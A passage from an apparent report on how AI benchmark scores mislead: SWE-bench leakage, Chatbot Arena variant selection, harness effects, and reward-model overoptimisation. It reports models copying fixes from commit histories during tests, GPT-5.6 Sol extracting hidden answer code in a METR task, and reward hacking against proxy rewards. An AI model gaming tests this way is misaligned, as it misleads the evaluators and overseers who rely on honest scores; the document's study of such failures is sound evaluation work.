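This is strong evidence that all three developers' models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI published examples without a count for each model, so readers can't tell how many answers leaked or whether leakage changed the ranking. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve tasks that appeared in their training data, but doesn't quantify the effect. It concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software development. The published evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a gain of a few points near 80% could easily come from memory.

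### What maintainers would accept

Code that nobody wants might pass even a sound test with no leakage. In March 2026 METR reported a study in which it asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark, to review 296 patches written by five AI models. They judged each patch as they would a normal pull request, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

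The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, even though all had previously been accepted into the projects. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if 60% of a model's patches pass the tests and maintainers would accept 24%, the adjusted acceptance rate is about 35%, or about 25 points below the test pass rate.

The average gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment for human fixes, it was 34.9 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Some of the rejected patches were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue.

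METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
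| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when solutions are judged by the tests, well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the two tie for last when maintainers judge them. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models', which would explain part of its drop. But the time horizons based on maintainers' decisions are unstable, because most tasks in the benchmark take similar amounts of time and METR had to extrapolate. METR considers only the size of the overall gap reliable, so the change in ranking is only a reason to check GPT-5's code.

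The models had one attempt at each task, while human programmers can usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Its reviewers also worked without the automatic checks that projects normally run. So although the study shows that a project couldn't necessarily use 60% of the patches as they are from a model that scores 60% on the tests, it doesn't show that the model can't write acceptable ones.

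### Which faults come from heavy use

New tasks graded in the same way would have the same gap between test results and maintainers' judgments, so a large gap is not score inflation. The three kinds of fault found in SWE-bench Verified have different causes, and writing new tasks would not fix all of them.

| Fault | Effect on the score | What heavy use adds | Would new tasks built in the same way help? |
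|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct fixes | Too low, unless the model knows the hidden details | Nothing directly | No |
| Original fixes are in the training data | Too high | More copies of the tasks online, and more reason to train on similar material | Yes, until the new fixes leak |
| Tests accept code that maintainers would reject | Overstates how useful the model is | A wider gap, if developers improve only what the tests check | No |

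Leakage is the fault most closely tied to heavy use, but the connection is weak. The fixes were public before SWE-bench existed, and the task ID that Gemini received consists of the project's name and the pull request number. So Gemini could have learned the fix from GitHub without seeing a copy of the benchmark.

If competition over the benchmark had narrowed what developers work on, the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates should have widened over time. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. And the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Such narrowing is plausible,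 especially since developers also use tests of this kind as training rewards, but METR's data don't establish it.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built with longer tasks and more programming languages. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The center switched its dashboard to SWE-bench Pro because the best models were approaching the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-Touch*'s comparison, the original fixes in SWE-bench Pro change an average of 361 lines.

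OpenAI had checked SWE-bench Pro for leakage with the same method and found fewer and milder cases. No model could reproduce a complete fix. But the tasks again came from the history of existing projects, so there was little reason to expect better tests.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the same article, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents examined each task several times, running its tests and reading failed attempts, before a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five software engineers judged each task. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the second found 249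 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes an earlier audit of the whole set, done without OpenAI's resources. That audit classified 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable, sometimes because the tests required the exact class names of the original solution. OpenAI's count is higher partly because it includes tasks whose tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agents identified this as the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to 23.3% and 24.7%, close to the top of the earlier audit's range.

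Broken tasks cannot explain the rise in scores. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed. Even if these included all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken, the model must have passed at least 338 of the other 482, or 70%. The starting score of 23.3% meant 170 passes, at most 35% of those 482 tasks. So the success rate on the apparently sound tasks at least roughly doubled.

From the same numbers, the best model seems to have passed some tasks it should have failed. It failed about 144 tasks, but the engineers found about 180 with faults other than tests that check too little, so it must have passed at least 36 of those. The agents' figures give a minimum of 26. Some of these tasks may still have been solvable with luck or a good sense of the project's conventions. Others may have required knowing the original fix, as with GPT-5.2's 31 tasks.

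Some models found the original fix during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro by the time of OpenAI's audit. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had found some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every past change to the code. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a similar finding about Claude from the company Datacurve. Such copying, like web searches during a test, is visible in the log of the model's commands. Removing the records of later changes from the test environment prevents the copying.

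Score inflation on SWE-bench Pro is therefore well established for the runs in which models copied a fix, but its overall size is unknown. Measuring it would require rerunning the leading models without access to the history or writing new tasks of equal difficulty, and neither audit did this. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a SWE-Bench Pro V2, described as cleaner and harder to game, which may settle some of these questions.

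### DeepSWE

*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE. Datacurve released DeepSWE in May 2026, and its design addresses two of the faults in the earlier benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks based on 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Its authors wrote every task from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so no commit history contains them. They also wrote the grading programs by hand to check what the finished software does rather than how the code is written. The model works without internet access.

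In *SWE-Touch*'s comparison, DeepSWE's reference solutions change 730 lines on average, about twice as many as in SWE-bench Pro and more than 50 times as many as in SWE-bench Verified. Tasks this large take more work to write, which probably explains why DeepSWE has only 113. For a model that scores 75%, the standard error from the choice of tasks is about 4 points, compared with 2 points for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Running each task four times, as DeepSWE's leaderboard does, reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts but does not make up for the small number of tasks. DeepSWE is less exposed to faulty tests and old leaks than SWE-bench Verified, but worse at distinguishing models of similar ability.

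DeepSWE also tests the same kind of work as SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In all three, a model must change a program to add a feature or fix a bug. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues) has separate tests for three other parts of a programmer's job: answering questions about a large body of code, writing tests, and reorganising code without changing what it does. A company that picks a coding model by its DeepSWE score learns little about how well the model does these tasks. This gap in the benchmark is not evidence that developers have neglected such work.

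Original tasks are guaranteed to be fresh only on the day they are released. At DeepSWE's launch, GPT-5.5 came first and GPT-5.4 solved 56% of the tasks. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of an 89-task subset in tests by Qin and colleagues. The two percentages come from different task sets and test runs, so they show only roughly how fast scores have risen, but the rise raises the same question as the one on SWE-bench Pro.

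### How much of the MaxxBench drop is difficulty

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo tried to answer it in October 2026 with MaxxBench. They made small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, such as requiring lower-case file names, and updated the reference solutions and grading programs to match. As with altered arithmetic problems, a lower score on the new versions may mean that a model had memorised the original tasks.

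*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of the experiment with two models:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 18% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 19% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain both drops. With 89 tasks, the standard error of each drop is at most 6 or 7 points, and probably less because the altered tasks closely match the originals. The exact size of each drop is uncertain, and the difference between the two models' drops isn't meaningful. Kimi K3.1 Pro stays ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the altered tasks, so the experiment shows no distortion in their ranking.

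Greater difficulty could explain the whole drop, because adding a requirement to a task gives a model one more thing to get wrong. If a model that can solve the original overlooked or mishandled the change 18 or 19% of the time, its score would fall by as much as Qin and colleagues observed, even if the model had never seen the task. Their experiment includes no comparison that could rule this out, so it doesn't justify their suggestion that the models have overfitted to the benchmark.

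Running both versions on a model that finished training before DeepSWE came out would help separate difficulty from familiarity. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro are both too new for this. Suppose an older model scored 56% on the originals and 48% on the altered tasks (invented numbers). It would have lost 14% of its successes with no chance to memorise anything. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost the same share because of difficulty, that would account for about 11 of its 13.3 points and leave about 2 that might be inflation. The older model should be as strong as possible, because a weak one may lose more of its successes to any added requirement.

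The failed attempts may also contain evidence of memorization. If a failed patch would have passed the original task's tests, the model solved the old version of the task instead of the one it was given. It could have done so from memory or because it read the new task carelessly, so this check also needs the older model for comparison.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may have memorised benchmark tasks, since it also kept following hidden rules from Terminal-Bench after researchers had edited the tasks to contradict them. Nobody has reported such behaviour for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, yet it lost almost the same share of its successes. If memorisation were the main cause of the losses, Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have lost clearly more. With only two models, this is weak evidence that the main cause was task difficulty.

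## Checking which results were chosen for publication

A published score can mislead even if the test is sound and no questions leaked, because developers decide which results to publish. They can test many versions of a model and publish only the best one's score, which inflates it, as calculated earlier. They also choose which benchmarks to report and which settings to use. The best-documented dispute over such choices concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard later renamed LMArena and now called Arena.

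### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to the site types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. This gives each model a strength β such that

probability that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi)).

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Multiplying a strength by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adding a constant turns it into a rating. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them, and one rated 10 points above should win only 51%.

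The Bradley–Terry model can rank two AI models that were never compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it predicts that A would usually beat C. This works only if the requests stay similar over time and enough comparisons link the models. The ratings must also cover all the models a developer tested, or an unbiased selection of them.

### Private testing before release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the score of the one they released. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete there.

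From January to March 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* recorded 5,864 battles on Chatbot Arena and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. It traced 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, but none to an academic laboratory. Meta's variants appeared shortly before it released Llama 4, and it had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. These counts are approximate because a model can name the wrong developer, and some attributions depend on a single reply.

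Singh and colleagues concluded that only a few favoured companies knew about private testing. LMArena disputes this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that the policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025.

### What picking the best variant is worth

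The two sides seem far apart on the size of the advantage, but they mostly disagree about how much the variants differ.

If all the variants are identical, their ratings differ only by luck in the votes. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues calculate that choosing the highest-rated of 50 identical variants adds 17.7 points, but their approximation runs high for so few variants. The exact average for 50 normal draws gives a gain of about 14 points, and LMArena puts it at about 11. Even 17.7 points would raise a model's expected share of votes against an equal rival only from 50% to 52.5%.

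Variants that differ in quality produce larger gains. The main text of the revised paper reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but a summary box in the same version gives about 100 points from 10. LMArena correctly objects that the researchers chose the spread between variants themselves, so neither number measures what happened on the Arena.

Most of the gain from choosing the top-scoring variant can be real rather than luck. Suppose the true ratings of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The top scorer's measured rating will be about 47 points above the average variant's. About 43 of those points reflect a real advantage with Arena voters, which would persist in new votes, and about 4 are luck. LMArena is therefore right that large gains must come mostly from finding a better model, at least if "better" means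 more popular on the Arena.

This doesn't make the ranking fair. A rival that enters only one variant can't test which one Arena voters like best, and more votes won't remove that disadvantage. The chosen variant may also be better only at pleasing those voters.

Singh and colleagues tried the strategy on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who keeps the higher of two such ratings benefits from that error. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-rated version, but this is only one pair.

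### Who receives the Arena's data

Testing on the Arena also gives developers data. A company that serves its model through its own interface sees every request sent to the model, while one whose model runs on another company's servers may be able to get only 20% of its model's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined.

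LMArena objected to an earlier claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the figure at 40.9%. Most of this difference comes from the definition of "open". In the revised paper, fully open-source models account for 8.9% of the data, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%. LMArena also says it shows the best models more often to improve the service for users. This favours the large companies even if the rule is the same for everyone.

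The data could help a developer prepare for future votes because users repeat requests. Of the requests Cohere received through the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

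| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, hence the paper's claim of a 112% gain. LMArena points out that no human voted in this experiment, so the claim does not apply to Arena ratings. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's, but that correlation is for existing models and might weaken once somebody trains a model for the test.

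The MMLU results don't show that the improvement was limited to the Arena either. Training on real conversations could make a model better at open-ended requests in general without teaching it more facts. Having people judge the model's answers to requests from another source would have tested this directly. The experiment does show that Arena data can greatly improve results on Arena-like requests, so unequal access to it could matter.

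### Models that stop competing

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. This shift would not raise the score of a retired model that is good at Russian.

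In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four. The simulation deliberately used models with very different strengths, so it shows that retiring a model can distort rankings, but not how large the distortion was on the real leaderboard.

### What has changed since

LMArena promised to mark a released model's rating as provisional until the model received 2,000 fresh votes, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, retired models have appeared on a public list since June 2025. In September, LMArena (2025) added a public log of changes to its methods. Arena (2026) now treats every rating based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

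New votes correct best for luck if the site uses only those votes. If it combines 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, an 11-point bias shrinks only to about 7 points.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly recommended publishing the scores of every variant tested and limiting how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena has defended publishing scores only for publicly available models, arguing that users can check those for themselves. Under that rule, readers cannot see how many variants a developer rejected or how those variants scored.

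### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranked model was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was not the one Meta released. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public model. They then noticed that the released version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style.

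LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this model was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 battles and added the released version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd.

The votes for the experimental model were real and its rating may have been accurate, but the error was applying that rating to another model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release, and Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ.

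### Style control

The Maverick case raised the question of how much voters reward presentation rather than content. In August 2024, the Arena's organisers had introduced a statistical correction for presentation called style control. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences between the two answers in length and in their use of headings, lists and bold text. Fitting the model to all the votes gives an estimate of how much each feature helps an answer win. The corrected ratings are each AI model's estimated strength after accounting for these effects.

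Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a 70-point lead. A writes longer answers, and the votes across all models suggest that a length difference of this size is worth 43 points. Subtracting those points leaves A with a 27-point lead, so it would be expected to win 54% of votes if both models wrote answers of equal length.

In the organisers' first analysis, length had by far the largest effect of the four features. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking after the correction, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. A model's rank can therefore depend partly on the length and formatting of its answers.

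The corrected rating still measures content imperfectly. Longer answers sometimes contain more useful information, in which case correcting for length removes some real quality. The correction also doesn't account for other features, such as flattery or emojis. Showing voters long and short versions of the same answer would more reliably separate the effects of length and content.

### Choosing the benchmarks

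*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) showed that, in several widely used collections of tasks, choosing different tasks could considerably change how methods ranked. A method may therefore seem superior because of which tasks researchers happened to use.

Developers who choose which benchmarks to report can also influence the comparison. Suppose two models are equally good on average over 20 benchmarks, but the gap between them varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the first developer reports only its five best comparisons, its model will lead by an average of 3.6 points. The second developer can claim an equal lead in the same way. Every reported score may be accurate, and rerunning the chosen benchmarks may well confirm it.

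Developers can easily report results selectively, since most benchmarks in the 2025 announcements appeared in only one company's. Baack and colleagues also found that developers describe the same benchmark as evidence of different abilities, depending on what they want to claim about their models. Selective reporting is hard to prove in any one case, but a reader can compare an announcement with the company's previous one and ask why a benchmark is missing.

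### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its tools and memory. Reiter (2025) describes an early dispute about this. A researcher ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified with a different set-up from OpenAI's and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to discover, and its score compares the number of actions the model needs with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives all developers' models the same simple interface and lets each model choose which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarise long conversations. ARC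 Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison put Astra's score at 99.9% and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's improvement is still very large, but part of the gap in the popular comparison came from the adapter rather than the model.

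OpenAI has a reasonable case for using its own settings. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to use retained reasoning, and its products also retain it, so a harness that discards it may underestimate the performance customers get.

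Using the same harness for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since it may suit some models better than others. ARC Prize now publishes both the adapter score and the Standard scores. A customer who will use OpenAI's features should compare the adapter score with rivals' scores under their own recommended settings. Someone who wants to know how models do with the same minimal help should use the Standard scores.

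Published figures can also change after launch. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found changes to five figures. Astra's reported hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, harness and run.

### How METR counted runs with cheating

The rules for scoring a run can matter even more than the harness. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

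| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR's standard rule counts these runs as failures, which may underestimate the model because it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

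METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. If METR had published only one figure, readers could not have known that another defensible rule could change it more than sixfold.

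### Questions to ask about a published score

- How many versions of the model did the developer test, and does the score include the results used to choose between them?
- Is the tested model exactly the one that customers can use?
- Who chose the benchmarks, and which ones from the developer's previous announcement are missing?
- Did all the models in the comparison have the same harness, reasoning effort and number of attempts? If not, did each have the settings its developer recommends?
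- How did the evaluator count cheating, crashes and unfinished runs, and what would the score be under another reasonable rule?
- Has the developer changed the figure since first publishing it, and did it explain why?

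## Finding where optimising a reward model stops helping

When developers optimise a chatbot's answers for a higher reward model score, the answers usually improve at first. Beyond some point, they stop improving or get worse while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. Developers have to find that point, but they can't do so from the reward model's score.

### From comparisons to a reward model

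Developers build a reward model from people's choices between pairs of answers. They take a language model and add an output that scores any answer to a request with a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, which the Arena also uses for its ratings, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person will prefer one to the other.

If one answer scores one point higher than the other, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the choices people made, by reducing a loss equal to the average of −log(probability given to the recorded choice). A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Researchers usually set it at the average score of the starting model's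 answers.

Developers can then keep the highest-scoring of n answers (best-of-n sampling) or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the updated chatbot writes new answers for the next round of training. Best-of-n requires more compute for each request, while reinforcement learning requires more during training.

### Measuring how far the model has moved

Researchers measure the amount of optimisation by how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those of the starting model. If P is the probability that the optimised model gives an answer and Q is the probability that the starting model does, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

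KL = sum over all answers of P × log(P/Q)

with natural logarithms. It is 0 if the two models behave identically. Suppose a model that gave each of two answers half the time now gives one of them 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37.

For best-of-n there is an exact formula. Let u be the fraction of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. Picking the best of n makes that answer n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers gives

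KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Ten samples give a KL divergence of 1.4 and a thousand give 5.9, so it grows slowly with the number of samples.

### The gold-model experiment

Finding the turning point by experiment requires measuring the true quality of answers at many levels of optimisation, and collecting enough human judgments for that is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a chatbot against each small model and checked the results with the gold model.

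The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves described the gold score:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly they fade. Both depend on the reward model and its data, and their values can't be compared between the two formulas. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

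The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, which is at d = a/(2b). The gold score there is a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. The table shows the curve on either side of the peak.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
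| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping early loses little of the gain. A hundred samples, a fourteenth of the number needed to reach the peak, give 94% of the maximum gain. But a developer who misjudges b can lose the whole gain. If b is 0.4, the gold score peaks at 0.63 with only about 12 samples, and at 1,400 samples no gain is left.

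For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b × log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4. Reducing b to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 20, so a developer can't locate it accurately from rough estimates of a and b. The formula also fails very close to the starting model, where it gives an infinite slope.

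### What moved the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686. Going over the same comparisons four times reduced the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

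The size of the chatbot mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared chatbots with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both chatbots' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a KL limit that works for one method can't be used to set the limit for the other.

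Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning to keep the chatbot close to the starting model. In this experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the small reward model's score was higher with it, so the penalty widened the gap. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can keep a model from passing the peak, but the developer still has to know where the peak is to set the penalty's strength.

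The experiment also leaves out errors in human labels. The gold model defines quality, so the measured decline reflects only the small models' failure to match it. People can also prefer the worse answer, for instance because it merely looks good.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The 2022 curves did not give a clear rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived one in 2026 from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons between answers, and a fraction p of all the answers is relevant to any given request. If K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the average gain over the starting model can be at most

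σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

This formula has two limits. The best of N normal draws is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and a KL divergence of K allows roughly as much selection as choosing from e^K answers, which gives the first limit. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only about 2pM are relevant to the request. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so more optimisation cannot help once K exceeds log(2pM).

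Suppose p is 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, the data limit on K is 5.3 and the largest possible gain is 3.3σ. With 100,000, the limit is 7.6 and the largest possible gain is 3.9σ. Ten times as much data therefore increases the largest possible gain by only a fifth.

K should therefore grow with log(pM), but this rule does not give an exact stopping point because nobody can measure p directly for a real set of comparisons. The proof also guarantees only the gain that goes with log(p√M), which is smaller by a factor of up to √2. For best-of-n, a developer with ten times as many comparisons should probably sample between three and ten times as many answers.

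To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. They ran best-of-n on 128 new requests, with up to 8,192 answers per request, and recorded the highest average gold score reached with each reward model. These peak scores followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward models, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

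This is strong evidence that the gains from extra data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest reward models, plain log M fitted about as well (0.990), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The researchers also increased M by adding new requests with 300 comparisons each, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied requests. They did not train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, but they tested a mathematical idealisation of that training.

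Their theory explains why gains level off, but not why quality falls afterwards. It assumes a reward model that makes the best possible use of the data, and further optimisation against such a model does no harm. The declines seen in practice must come from errors in real reward models.

### When rare errors dominate

The earlier comparison of normal and power-law errors suggested that large but rare errors are especially dangerous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty may fail to protect against them. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

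With such errors, a model can raise its average reward almost without moving away from the starting model. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a million has an error above 100. A chatbot that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 1, at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Giving answers with errors above 1,000 0.1% of the time also raises the average reward by at least 1, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. With even larger and rarer errors, the average reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero and the answers are on average no better than before. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the KL divergence would be close to 1 in both examples, so the penalty would still discourage this to some extent.

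The proof shows that such models exist, but training might never produce them. Rewards also did not seem to be heavy-tailed when Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score thousands of random token sequences and ordinary chatbot answers. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. The team also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A model that gave the best one 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more extreme ones may exist.

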